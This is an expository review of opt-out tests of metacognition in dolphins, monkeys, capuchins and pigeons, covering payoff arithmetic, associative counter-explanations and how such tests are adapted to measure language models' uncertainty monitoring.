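# Opt-out and future-planning tests of metacognition, from animals to language models

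## Testing self-knowledge without asking for a report

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive states, such as remembering or being unsure, and using the result to control behaviour. A student does both when she skips the exam questions she is unsure of and returns to them after answering the rest. Psychologists have mostly studied metacognition in people, by asking them what they remember or how sure they are. For some time researchers considered it a mainly or even uniquely human trait (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*). Experiments in the 1990s challenged that view by giving a dolphin and several monkeys a way to decline hard perceptual trials. Other researchers tested foresight, by watching whether scrub-jays, apes and ravens would prepare for a later need. Since 2025 researchers have adapted both designs to large language models, the programs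 behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of human text to predict how a passage continues.

### Monitoring and control

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) split cognition into two levels. At the object level a person reads, memorises and reasons. The meta-level holds a running model of that activity. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which lets the meta-level start, continue or stop object-level activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking brings in no information, so a system that controls without monitoring gets no information about what it is controlling. A system could also monitor well but be unable to change anything.

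Monitoring and control can therefore fail separately, and it is often hard to tell which one did. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. On the later test they recalled 49%. The students may have misjudged how well they had learned the material, which would be a failure of monitoring, or they may have had doubts and stopped anyway, which would be a failure of control. The recall score would be the same either way. An experimenter who only observes behaviour always faces this problem, because behaviour shows control, while the monitoring behind it has to be inferred.

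### Why not simply ask?

Nelson and Narens use subjective report as the main tool for studying monitoring in people, but they do not take it at face value. They compare it to a telescope. An early astronomer trusted the image, while a specialist in optics measures where the instrument distorts it. Similarly, the researcher treats a person's claim to know something as behaviour and compares it with whether the person then answers correctly.

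Unlike animals, language models readily produce introspective reports, but those reports may not reflect self-knowledge. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that a model with a compressed memory of much of what people have written can produce a convincing introspective answer by matching the situation to introspective passages in that text. For example, people tend to hedge when they give the date of a minor battle or the dose of a rare drug. A model that has picked up this pattern will hedge in the same places, whether or not it could have given the right answer. Its hedging would sound apt but provide no information about the model. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it does not establish that every introspective report is empty.

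There is also evidence that reports leave information out. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) compare the confidence a model states when asked, such as 70%, with the confidence researchers compute from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In the studies they review, computed confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. They suggest that models seem reluctant to express doubt because developers tune them towards answers people prefer, and people tend to rate answers lower when they express uncertainty. A model could therefore express too much doubt because it imitates human writers' hedging, or too little because it learned from human raters to sound confident.

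An experimenter can avoid both problems by letting the subject decline a test, and making declining beneficial only when the subject would probably have failed. The experimenter can then score whether the subject declines the right tests. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) suggest in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* that such a response may be functionally equivalent to a person saying "I do not know". A language model's opt-out is still text, but the experimenter only needs to check whether it came at the right moments, and need not read it as a description of anything.

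### The parts of an opt-out trial

Every opt-out experiment has a primary task, which is a discrimination, memory test or question that the experimenter can score as right or wrong. The subject can either attempt the task or decline it. Researchers who study language models also call declining abstaining, passing or delegating. Typically, a correct answer earns a large reward, an error earns nothing or brings a penalty, and declining earns a small guaranteed reward.

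The last ingredient is a comparison of accuracy between forced trials, where the subject cannot decline the test, and chosen trials, where it could have declined but took the test anyway. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports an experiment with two monkeys that has all these parts. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and looked left or right to indicate the direction of motion. On a random half of trials, a third target offered a smaller but guaranteed reward. The monkeys picked this "sure bet" most often when the motion was weak or brief, and they judged direction more accurately when they had turned it down than when it had not been offered. It was important to offer the sure bet at random, because withholding it mainly on hard trials would have lowered forced accuracy for reasons unrelated to the monkeys' judgment.

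A subject can be offered the opt-out before the test appears (a prospective judgment) or while the test is on view (a concurrent judgment). It can also make a retrospective judgment after answering, usually by placing a bet. The information available may differ between these moments. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* distinguishes working memory, which an animal has to keep active through the delay, from familiarity, which the sight of the test items can trigger immediately.

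Animals also typically need many hundreds of trials before they use the opt-out strategically, according to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. Over that many trials, they could learn something other than what the experimenter intended.

### When it pays to decline

Suppose a correct answer gains R, an error loses L, and declining brings a sure reward s. Let p be the chance that the subject's answer would be correct. Answering is then worth, on average,

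p × R − (1 − p) × L

and declining is worth s. Answering is the better choice when the first quantity is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (R + L) > s + L, and so the rule is to answer only if

p > (s + L) / (R + L).

With R = 1, L = 0.5 and s = 0.25, the threshold is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5, so the subject should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. A larger penalty (L) or sure reward (s) raises the threshold, and a larger reward for correct answers (R) lowers it.

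The rule also shows when an opt-out test is useless. A pure guess on a four-choice question is right a quarter of the time, so if the threshold is below 0.25, even a subject that knows nothing should answer everything, and its failure to decline is no evidence about its monitoring. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, used this boundary to sort payoffs for language models, with refusing worth zero. A gain of 3 for a right answer against a loss of 1 for a wrong one puts the threshold at chance, a gain of 8 against a loss of 1 puts it at one ninth, and a gain of 1 against a loss of 8 puts it at eight ninths. In that last setting, a model that is 95% confident should still answer, since its expected score is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, compared with zero for refusing.

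Some of the models' outputs did not follow this arithmetic. In one sample, with the same 95% confidence and the same payoffs, the model reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain and so favoured refusing. Since its stated confidence was the same, this was a failure of control. Wu and colleagues also found the opposite failure. When a correct answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, refusing was always the best policy, yet models refused only 6–42% of graduate-level science questions. They refused 93–99% of the time in a gambling problem with equivalent payoffs and no question to answer. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, opt-out data should be read with caution, because a subject can have a usable sense of its own uncertainty and fail to combine it with the payoffs.

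Animals also depart from the rule because many are averse to risk. They prefer a fixed amount of food to a variable amount with the same average, as Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) point out in *Metacognition in animals*. The paper models this aversion by raising each reward to a power c below 1. Take a two-choice test in which the sure reward is half the size of the prize and errors carry no penalty. A subject that cares only about average reward has a threshold of 0.5, and since even a guess is right half the time, it has no reason to decline. With c = 0.5, half a reward is worth 0.71 of a full one, so the threshold rises to 0.71 and declining makes sense on the harder trials. The rule therefore gives a precise threshold only when the subject's attitude to risk is known, and with animals the researcher has to estimate that attitude from the same choices the rule is supposed to explain.

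### What declining does to accuracy

Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced trials avoids some of this difficulty, because the subject doesn't have to decline at the ideal rate. For example, in 100 four-choice memory trials, a subject might remember on half and get 90% of those right, then guess on the other half, which it has forgotten, and get 25% right. If it must take every test, its forced accuracy is (45 + 12.5) / 100 = 57.5%.

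Now let it decline, imperfectly. It passes on 10% of the trials it remembers and 80% of those it has forgotten.

| | Trials | Correct if all forced | Trials taken | Correct among those taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Forgotten | 50 | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 57.5 | 55 | 43 |

Accuracy on chosen trials is 43 out of 55, or about 78%. This is higher because the subject declined most of the trials on which it would have guessed, not because its memory improved. A subject that declined 45 trials at random would skip remembered and forgotten ones in equal proportion, so its accuracy would stay at 57.5% on average.

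Under the payoffs from the derivation (R = 1, L = 0.5, s = 0.25), taking every test on the same trials earns 36.25 points on average. The selective decliner earns 48.25. The random decliner earns about 31, less than if it had never declined, because it gives up good trials for a small reward as often as bad ones.

According to Jozefowiez and colleagues, researchers usually require two signs before they credit an animal with metacognition: it declines more often when the task is harder, and it is more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones. The selective decliner shows both, but a subject could show both without monitoring anything.

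### The same gain from a visible cue

Suppose that each trial has a delay between study and test, short on 55 trials and long on 45. Long delays cause forgetting, so 40 of the 50 forgotten trials have a long delay, compared with 5 of the 50 remembered ones. A second subject has learned from past rewards that it does badly on tests after a long delay, and it declines all 45 of them, which make up 10% of its remembered trials and 80% of its forgotten ones. It takes the other 55 tests, gets 43 right on average, and reaches the same 78% as the first subject. Someone who only timed the delays could have made the same decisions.

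Comparing trials with the same delay would tell the two apart. On the 55 short-delay trials, forced accuracy is 78%. The clock-watcher takes all of these trials, so its chosen accuracy is also 78% and its advantage disappears. A subject that declined 10% of remembered and 80% of forgotten trials at every delay would score about 87% on the short-delay tests it took. The overall accuracy gain cannot distinguish them, so it does not show what information a subject uses to decide when to decline.

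Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), keeps this question apart from the question of whether an animal behaves metacognitively at all. For the latter he sets four behavioural criteria:

1. There is a primary behaviour that the experimenter can observe and score for accuracy or efficiency.
2. Performance on it varies, since without both successes and failures there is nothing for the subject to track.
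3. There is a secondary behaviour, such as skipping a question, from which the experimenter can infer monitoring or regulation.
4. The experimenter explicitly tests whether the two behaviours correlate, for instance whether the skipped questions are ones the subject could not answer.

Hampton considers the fourth test most powerful when the experimenter manipulates the knowledge directly, for example by leaving some material out of training and seeing whether the subject skips questions about it. The clock-watcher meets all four criteria. Hampton accepts this because he uses "metacognition" broadly, to mean adaptive control of cognition by any mechanism. The clock-watcher does not meet the narrower definition given at the start of this section, which requires the subject to monitor a cognitive state.

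The cases differ in the source of the signal. A public cue is information about difficulty that an outside observer could also use, such as a long delay or the topic of a question. A private cue is available only to the subject, such as the strength of its own memory. Hampton illustrates the difference with two questions you might be asked as a psychologist. A colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, and you find out by trying to recall it. A friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, and you say yes without searching your memory, because you know your own training and what six-year-olds ask. The friend could have predicted your answer to his question about as well as you could, but he could not have predicted whether you would remember the title.

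Public cues include the animal's own visible behavior. An animal that does not know the answer often hesitates or looks back and forth between the options, and it might learn to decline whenever it does so. This is an associative explanation, meaning that past rewards in similar situations drive the response and the subject does not monitor any cognitive state.

Hampton argues that researchers can infer a private cue in animals only by ruling out the likely public ones. He concedes that his list of alternatives is probably incomplete, so every positive conclusion is provisional. Subias and colleagues note that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge. A public cue therefore does not prove that an animal lacks metacognition, although it does mean that the experiment has not demonstrated it.

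### Measuring what a language model knows

The same logic applies to language models, but the researcher has some extra tools. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability, called the token probability, to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can see the probability of each answer letter if the developer makes these numbers available.

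Entropy combines those numbers into one measure of how evenly the model has spread its probability. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers. Four equally likely letters give an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If one letter has 97% and the others 1% each, entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. High entropy means the model is uncertain, but a model with low entropy can still be wrong.

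Researchers use these measures, but the model does not. Ackerman notes that a model has no direct access to its token probabilities while it is computing what to write, because its final layer produces them. It may have access to an earlier internal signal that correlates with them. If a model declines mostly high-entropy questions, that is evidence that it used either such a signal or a public cue that happens to track entropy.

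In a baseline test, the researcher first gives the model the same questions without the opt-out, to measure what it knows. Forced trials serve this purpose in animal experiments, but a monkey's forced and chosen trials are different trials, so the experimenter can compare only averages. Because a model can answer the identical question twice with no memory of the first time, the researcher can check, question by question, whether it declines the ones it got wrong.

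Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial learning from text and shapes how it answers, including when it refuses or admits ignorance. Ackerman suspects it accounts for some of the differences he found between models of similar ability. Post-training can make a model reluctant to pass even when it is very uncertain, or so cautious that it declines many questions it could have answered. The number of questions a model declines is therefore weak evidence about its monitoring. Which questions it declines is better evidence, once researchers account for public cues such as topic.

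## A dolphin and monkeys that could decline hard perceptual trials

This line of research began with an experiment on a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua, which the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published in 1995. Natua heard a tone, judged whether it was high or low, and could decline any trial. Two years later, members of the same group published similar experiments with monkeys and people. In all of these studies, subjects declined most often when they could no longer tell the stimuli apart, and researchers have disagreed since about what this means.

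### The dolphin's tones

On half the trials, Natua heard a repeating tone of 2,100 Hz, and the correct response was to press the "High" paddle. On the other half, he heard a lower tone, anywhere from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz, and the correct response was "Low". Training began with an easy contrast between 2,100 and 1,200 Hz. The experimenters raised the low tones until Natua was struggling, then adjusted the difficulty to his performance so that he kept hearing tones he could barely distinguish from 2,100 Hz. A correct response earned fish, and an error led to a short timeout without rewards.

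The escape response earned no fish either, but it moved Natua to a new trial that the experimenters had chosen to be easy. He gave up an uncertain chance of a fish and soon had a good chance of earning one.

Natua mostly answered "Low" to the easier low tones and "High" to the 2,100 Hz tone. His threshold between the two responses was about 2,080 Hz, according to *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019). He escaped most often near 2,085 Hz, which is 15 Hz below the high tone, or roughly an eighth of a semitone (the interval between neighbouring piano keys).

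The dolphin's behaviour in the water also changed with the difficulty of the trial. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, report that on easy trials he swam to the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. On hard trials he slowed down, wavered between the paddles, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch on each trial rated these behaviours, and a factor analysis (a statistical search for a common dimension behind several ratings) found one strong factor of hesitation and wavering. The curve of this factor against pitch had much the same shape as the curve of his escapes.

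People who did the same kind of task also escaped sparingly and mostly near their threshold, and they said they escaped when they did not know the answer. Natua could not report his reasons, and the similarity between his curve and theirs does not show that he escaped for the same reason, because different processes can produce the same curve.

### Pixel densities for monkeys and people

Monkeys soon replaced dolphins in this research, partly because a monkey working for small food rewards can complete about ten times as many trials in a day. In *The uncertain response in humans and animals*, Smith, Shields and colleagues (1997) gave people and monkeys a visual discrimination task with two primary responses and the option of escaping to easier trials. When the task kept people near their perceptual threshold, they escaped selectively from the difficult trials.

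In what became the standard task, the subject sees a box partly filled with lit pixels and moves a cursor to one symbol if the box is sparse, to another if it is dense, or to a question mark to decline the trial. One later version had 60 density levels, each 1.8% denser than the last, with the sparse-dense boundary between levels 30 and 31. Rhesus monkeys commonly decline most often near the boundary, as Natua did.

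Another 1997 experiment, by Wendy Shields, Smith and David Washburn, used pixel density in a harder task. Each trial showed two boxes, and the subject had to respond "Same" if their densities matched and "Different" if they did not. The experimenters adjusted the size of the difference to the subject's recent performance to keep the task hard. They also mixed trials at several overall densities, so no particular density predicted the right answer and the subject had to compare the two boxes.

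Two monkeys and six people took this test. Both groups declined most often when the difference was so small that "Same" and "Different" were about equally plausible. The monkeys' response profile correlated with the human profile at 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### Uncertainty or learned avoidance?

A peak at the threshold rules out several simple explanations. An animal that pressed the escape paddle at random or out of boredom would press it equally often at every pitch. One that disliked high tones would escape more and more as the pitch rose, up to 2,100 Hz. The position of the peak also depended on Natua's hearing. If uncertainty drives escaping, a dolphin with poorer hearing, and therefore a lower threshold, should have escaped most often at a lower pitch.

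The associative account explains the peak differently. Tones near the threshold caused most of Natua's errors, and errors brought timeouts. Over many trials, those tones, and pressing either primary paddle after hearing them, could have become slightly unpleasant. Escaping led to an easy trial and probably a fish. He could therefore have learned to escape from such tones without monitoring his own hearing, as an animal learns to avoid a place where it has been shocked.

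The same account explains why the peak was a little below 2,100 Hz rather than right next to it. Half of all trials were true 2,100 Hz tones, so when a tone sounded almost exactly like 2,100 Hz, "High" was usually correct and earned the dolphin fish. The dolphin earned fish least often on tones that sounded slightly lower.

Another version of the objection is that Natua treated the hard tones as a third category. A person sorting colours into red and yellow, if given a third button, might press it for orange without feeling unsure. Smith, Jackson and Church reply that Natua's task had no such middle category. The hard tones were a fraction of a semitone from the high one, and he heard the tones about a minute apart, with the trainer's signals and other sounds in between. They compare him to a person in the shower who can't tell whether the phone is ringing, and who is not identifying a third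 kind of sound halfway between ringing and silence.

This is a good reply to the category version. If Natua could reliably recognise 2,085 Hz as a pitch of its own, he would have known it was not 2,100 Hz and could have pressed "Low" to earn a fish. The reply is less effective against learned avoidance, because an animal that hears a tone imprecisely, and so slightly differently each time, can still learn that impressions in a certain range tend to lead to bad outcomes. Smith's own group conceded part of this point in 2008, using formal models to show that low-level avoidance can explain some of the published results.

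The same-different experiment is harder to explain as avoidance, because the monkeys had no single density to avoid. A defender of the avoidance account can answer that the relation between the boxes is itself a stimulus, and that the monkeys learned to avoid pairs that looked nearly equal. In their 2009 review, Smith and colleagues object that if every relation, memory and thought counts as a stimulus, then conscious metacognition in people is also stimulus control, and the word "stimulus" no longer distinguishes anything. They accept, however, that readers with different theoretical leanings will disagree about whether doubt about a relation is abstract enough to settle the matter.

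Natua's hesitation doesn't settle the question either, because wavering is a public cue that he could have learned to act on. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that such behaviour is hard to classify, because an animal also feels its own movements in a way no observer can. The paper adds that in people this kind of behaviour contributes to judgments of confidence and difficulty. Wavering might therefore be part of uncertainty monitoring rather than an alternative to it.

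Natua could also escape on any trial. Because he was never forced to answer, the experimenters could not compare his accuracy on chosen and forced trials at a single pitch, such as 2,085 Hz. They therefore could not tell whether his escapes depended on anything besides the tone.

### Rewards and timeouts out of order

If reward history drives declining, an animal that cannot link outcomes to particular stimuli should have trouble learning when to decline. Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006), in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, tested this with two monkeys on the sparse-dense task. The monkeys worked through a block of trials without feedback. At the end, they received all the rewards they had earned, one after another, and then all the timeouts. A monkey might learn how many errors it had made, but it could not tell which boxes it had got wrong.

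One of the two monkeys still declined trials adaptively. He kept doing so when the experimenters moved him to new density ranges, where he saw difficult boxes only under deferred feedback.

His results allow a direct comparison between the two explanations. The task had 26 density levels, with "Sparse" correct for levels 1 to 13 and "Dense" for levels 14 to 26. The monkey put the boundary in the wrong place. His two response curves crossed at level 9, so he tended to call boxes from level 10 upwards dense, although levels 10 to 13 were officially sparse. This produced a large gap between how well he did and how close he was to his own boundary:

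| Density level | Correct when he answered | Distance from his own boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95% | 3 levels |
| 13 | 24% | 4 levels |

The monkey declined levels 6 and 13 equally often, though an animal that had learned to avoid badly rewarded boxes should have declined level 13 far more often. Across all levels, how often he declined had almost no relation to his accuracy. He declined most often at level 9, and the rate fell evenly on both sides.

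At level 13 he was usually wrong but had no way to find that out, and the box was well inside what he took to be the dense range. A learner with full access to the reward record would have declined more often there and gained more reward. He did not, as one would expect if he was responding to how hard the decision was for him.

This result rules out the version of the objection in which the monkey learns to avoid each hard stimulus from his errors on it, but it does not rule out learning altogether. When the monkey entered a new density range, he briefly received immediate feedback on the easiest boxes at the two ends, and he could have generalized what he learned there towards the middle. Also, only one of the two monkeys showed this result, and the other's failure needs an explanation too.

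In a 2010 study led by Justin Couchman, Smith's group extended the design from density to different judgments, such as whether a line was short or long or whether an ellipse was rounded or flattened. The monkeys could not solve some of these by judging how many pixels were lit. They still declined the most difficult trials under deferred feedback, although associating a pixel density with a timeout would not have helped them with ellipses.

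An animal might also decline because declining is itself rewarded. In many opt-out experiments it earns food, and Natua got an easy trial. In 2006, Michael Beran and colleagues removed these rewards in an experiment with two rhesus monkeys, which judged whether an array had more or fewer dots than a central value that varied from 3 to 7 between sessions. Declining only brought up the next trial, chosen at random. The monkeys still declined most often for the numbers closest to the central value, where they also made most of their errors.

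Smith and colleagues argue that it is circular to explain declining merely as a way to avoid a timeout and reach the next reward sooner. A monkey that declined every trial would never earn anything, and one that declined easy trials would delay its food by several seconds each time. Declining speeds up reward only for a monkey that can already pick out the trials it is likely to fail. The argument is sound, but that ability could be a learned response to certain stimuli, so the argument does not settle the dispute over the signal.

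### Le Pelley's simulation and the reply

Couchman found that monkeys decline trials adaptively without feedback after each one. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012) argued that simple reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats responses that have been rewarded, can explain this finding.

Models of this type work in four steps, as Smith and colleagues describe them in their 2019 paper:

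1. The model arranges the animal's possible impressions of the stimulus in a row, for instance from very sparse to very dense.
2. For each position in the row it stores a strength for every available response.
3. After an outcome, it adjusts the strength of the response at that position, so rewards strengthen it and errors weaken it.
4. On a new trial the strengths at that position compete to determine the response.

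Near the boundary, both primary responses have led to many errors, so both are weak. The program can then select the "uncertain" response even if that response isn't strong. This process, called response competition, makes the program decline most often at the threshold, although nothing in the program represents doubt.

Such a model could still learn to decline hard trials under deferred feedback, which keeps it from linking errors near the boundary to the right density levels, because learning at the easy ends could be enough. Take 26 density levels again, with invented numbers, and suppose the learner gets immediate feedback only at the extremes. "Sparse" reaches a strength of 1 at level 1, and "Dense" reaches a strength of 1 at level 26. Each response also spreads to neighbouring levels, losing a tenth of its remaining strength at every step. By level 13, "Sparse" has dropped to 0.28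 and "Dense" to 0.25. If "Uncertain" has a constant strength of 0.36, it wins only at levels 11 to 16, so the learner declines in the middle without having learned from any errors there.

The example can also reproduce the behavior of the monkey with the misplaced boundary. If learning from the dense end generalizes further than learning from the sparse end, the two strengths cross to the left of the middle, and the learner declines most often there. A learner without metacognition can therefore show a mismatch between declining and accuracy like the one in the table.

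The weakness of the associative model is the constant 0.36, which represents the strength of declining. The modeler has to choose a value lower than the primary responses on easy trials and higher than both of them on hard ones. If declining earns food, the food explains its strength. In the dot-counting experiment, however, declining earned nothing, so the associative theorist has to explain why it has any strength. One possible answer is that avoiding timeouts is itself rewarding.

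Smith, Couchman and Beran (2014), in *Animal metacognition: A tale of two comparative psychologies*, replied that the associative descriptions do not cover important results, and that the focus on abstract mathematical models creates serious problems of interpretation. Smith, Jackson and Church later put the second point more bluntly, calling the models "psychologically empty". They argued that the models consist of a row of states, some numbers and a rule for choosing, and would also fit data from a person who is fully aware of being unsure and says so. If a good fit proved that behaviour was associative, it would prove that human metacognition was associative too.

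The reply succeeds against anyone who treats a good fit as proof of an associative mechanism, but it also weakens Smith's case. If the same equations describe both a conscious person and a simple learner, the shape of the curve showing how often subjects decline trials cannot distinguish the two, and a peak at the threshold is not strong evidence of metacognition. Le Pelley only needs to show that a simple learner can produce the curve. To go further, researchers need results in which declining behaves differently from ordinary learned responses.

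In a 2013 experiment by Smith's group, macaques did the sparse-dense task while also holding something in memory for a second task. Their "uncertain" responses dropped, while their "sparse" and "dense" responses remained largely intact. If declining were just another trained reaction to a range of densities, the extra load should have affected it about as much as the other responses. Declining evidently drew on working memory in a way that the other responses did not, which makes a simple reflex unlikely. However, a process can require working memory without involving any monitoring of the animal's own state.

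Smith, Jackson and Church wrote in 2019 that the debate over associative explanations had "largely evaporated". They had taken part in that debate, so their claim needs outside support. Subias and colleagues offer more cautious support in their 2024 review. They report a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain how nonhuman primates behave in these tests, and they base this on the full range of methods, including memory tests, rather than on perceptual thresholds alone.

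### Capuchins and the "middle" response

Tests on capuchins, which are New World monkeys, offer another way to distinguish between the explanations. If "uncertain" is a learned response to intermediate stimuli, then any monkey that can learn to respond "middle" to those stimuli should learn "uncertain" just as easily. In 2009, Beran, Smith and colleagues gave six capuchins both tasks, and each animal alternated between them. The boxes came in 42 densities, with the boundary between levels 21 and 22. In one task the third response declined the trial, while in the other it meant "middle" and earned a reward when the density was intermediate.

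The capuchins used the "middle" response readily and accurately. They hardly used the "uncertain" response at all.

One possible explanation, based on the payoff rule, is that a monkey may do well enough by answering every trial if the penalty for errors is small. The experimenters therefore raised the timeout for an error to 90 seconds, more than four times its previous length. They also removed the easiest densities, so that a monkey could no longer earn plenty of rewards while ignoring the hard ones. A correctly answered trial took about 3 seconds, so each timeout now lasted as long as 30 such trials. At a density where the monkey was guessing, it would make one error for every success and wait about 96 seconds per reward.

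Five of the six capuchins still almost never declined trials after the payoffs changed. The sixth began to, but the researchers suspected that repeated switching between tasks had taught him to treat the "uncertain" response as if it were "middle". The change in payoffs therefore had a small effect at most.

Smith and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms underlie the two responses. The capuchins could associate intermediate densities with a response, so they would have declined if declining required only that. Results from pigeons support the same argument, because pigeons are excellent associative learners but failed to decline adaptively in the experiments that the 2009 review cites, even when declining earned food.

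The capuchin result counts against the idea that "uncertain" is merely a name for a third category, but it is less damaging to associative accounts in general. "Middle" earned food when it was correct, and "uncertain" never did, so a learner driven by reward should learn to use "middle" faster, as the capuchins did. Harsher timeouts gave them more reason to decline, but declining still earned no reward. The result is also only indirect evidence about rhesus monkeys, which may have declined by association even if capuchins did not.

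Risk tolerance is another possible explanation. Two monkeys could be equally aware that a trial is difficult and differ only in their willingness to gamble on it. The one that likes to gamble would answer every trial, so its rate of declining would not rise with difficulty. The long timeouts make this less plausible as a full explanation, since a capuchin would have to be very fond of gambling to accept a 90-second wait after half its guesses. However, the monkeys would first have had to notice that declining avoided those waits, and an animal that rarely tries a response has few chances to learn what it does.

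Risk might also explain why some species decline trials. Peter Carruthers and a co-author, whose account Subias and colleagues discuss, propose that animals in these tests judge how risky a choice is without being aware of their own uncertainty. On this view, a rhesus monkey declines because answering seems too risky, and a capuchin answers because it minds risk less. The species would then differ in temperament rather than self-knowledge.

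Other tests suggest that the capuchins' difficulty was partly with the declining response itself. Subias and colleagues cite work in which capuchins accurately expressed confidence or doubt when they did not have to choose between doing so and answering the test. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) reports that capuchins looked for information when they lacked it, but did not adjust their search to the particular information that was missing. It concludes that they can probably detect a gap in their knowledge without being aware of what would fill it. A capuchin could therefore have been unsure about a box of intermediate density and still have pressed "Sparse" or "Dense".

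## Monkeys that chose whether to take a memory test

In the threshold experiments, the tone or the box determined how hard a trial was, so an animal could have learned which stimuli to avoid. Memory tests weaken this link between stimulus and difficulty, because a monkey may remember a picture on one trial and forget the same picture on another.

Smith and colleagues used this idea in a 1998 experiment that Hampton examines in his 2009 review. Two monkeys saw a list of four random polygons, one at a time, and then had to indicate whether a test polygon had been on the list. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle. When the experimenters let the monkeys opt out, they declined the test more often if the polygon came from the middle of the list. They could not have done this by avoiding particular polygons, because the experimenters assigned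 101 polygons to list positions at random, and nothing on the screen indicated which position the test polygon had occupied.

However, the opt-out appeared on the screen alongside the test, so a monkey that didn't recognise the polygon may have declined through response competition. It could also have learned to decline whenever it was slow to answer. One monkey, Baker, declined most often when the polygon had not been on the list, although he was quite accurate on those trials. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was also slow on them, which would support the idea that he declined because he was slow rather than because his memory was poor.

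### Hampton's experiment, trial by trial

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, made monkeys decide before they saw the test. He first trained two rhesus monkeys to study a picture and pick it out from several others after a delay. He then lengthened the delay until their accuracy was between chance and perfection, so that they would remember on some trials and forget on others. After this preparation, a trial had the following steps:

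1. The monkey studies a picture on a screen.
2. The picture disappears, and the monkey waits.
3. At the end of the delay, before any test pictures appear, the monkey chooses whether to take the test or decline it.
4. If it takes the test, it sees several pictures, and it earns a preferred food by picking the one it studied.
5. If it declines, it receives a less desirable food for certain.

On a third of the trials, the monkey had no choice at step 3 and had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on these forced tests, as we would expect if they tended to decline tests they were likely to fail.

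Hampton then changed how much the monkeys could remember by varying the delay. They declined the test more often after long delays than after short ones. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole*, a study of information seeking in an arctic fox, also describes this experiment and reports that the monkeys' matching got worse as delays grew, but that they stayed accurate even at long delays when they were free to decline. Hampton also included probe trials with no picture to study. The monkeys were still given the choice after the delay, and they declined the test on the overwhelming majority of these trials.

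### What the controls exclude

The monkeys chose while no test pictures were on the screen, so their choice could not have come from response competition or from a reaction to their own wavering between the pictures. These were two of the explanations that remained for the polygon experiment. The monkeys also worked with new pictures every day, so they probably had not learned to avoid particular ones.

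The delay is a public cue, so the clock-watcher from the first section would also decline more often at long delays. But the monkeys were still more accurate on chosen tests in the first part of the experiment, where the delay was the same on every trial and the clock-watcher would gain nothing by choosing. The monkeys also stayed accurate at long delays, which the clock-watcher would not.

An experimenter can normally only guess whether a monkey remembers a picture, whereas on the no-picture probes there was nothing to remember, so declining was certainly the right choice. The monkeys had never encountered these probes in training, so they had no reward history with them at first.

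A missing picture is itself a public cue, so a monkey might decline the probes because the trial looked wrong, without checking its memory. The probes are more useful against another explanation, which Hampton himself raises. A monkey might be attentive on some trials and inattentive on others, and learn to decline when its posture or general arousal is typical of inattention. This would explain the probes only if seeing a picture is what makes the monkey attentive.

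A sceptic could still explain these results by combining three public cues: elapsed time for the effect of delay, the missing picture for the probe trials, and the monkey's posture for its accuracy at a fixed delay. Memory strength explains all three results with a single cue, which is a good reason to prefer that explanation, as Hampton tentatively does.

If the monkeys did monitor their memories, they may have done so in a very simple way. Hampton sketches three possibilities:

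- The monkey detects that a memory is present but learns nothing about its content, as if a flag were up or down.
- It calls up an image of the picture and judges how vivid the image is.
- It tries to recall the episode of studying the picture.

All three would lead monkeys to decline the test in the same pattern. Only the last resembles what people usually mean by remembering an event, so the experiment is better evidence that monkeys have access to their memories than that they experience them as people do. In *Animals know more than we used to think*, a commentary published alongside the experiment, Griffin still welcomed it as a contribution to the scientific study of animal consciousness.

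### Pigeons that did not decline adaptively

Pigeons can also match a picture or colour to one they saw earlier, and their accuracy also varies. Between 1999 and 2008, Sara Shettleworth and her colleagues published several studies of whether pigeons would decline the harder tests, which the birds did not reliably do. In two of these studies, from 1999 and 2008, the pigeons had to choose before the test appeared, as Hampton's monkeys did, and neither study reported metacognitive performance.

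These failures help in interpreting the monkey results because they show that the procedure does not automatically lead animals to decline tests they are likely to fail, even when their memory is unreliable and they have a reason to opt out. The failures are weaker evidence about what pigeons can monitor. A pigeon could sense whether it remembers but never learn to use that sense when deciding whether to opt out, which would be a failure of control.

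Hampton's later overview, *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (2019), extends this caution to dogs, for which the evidence is also weak. He points out that researchers have studied non-primates much less and may not have found the right version of the task for each species. He would not conclude that the species really differ until researchers rule out such technical reasons.

### New tests for experienced monkeys

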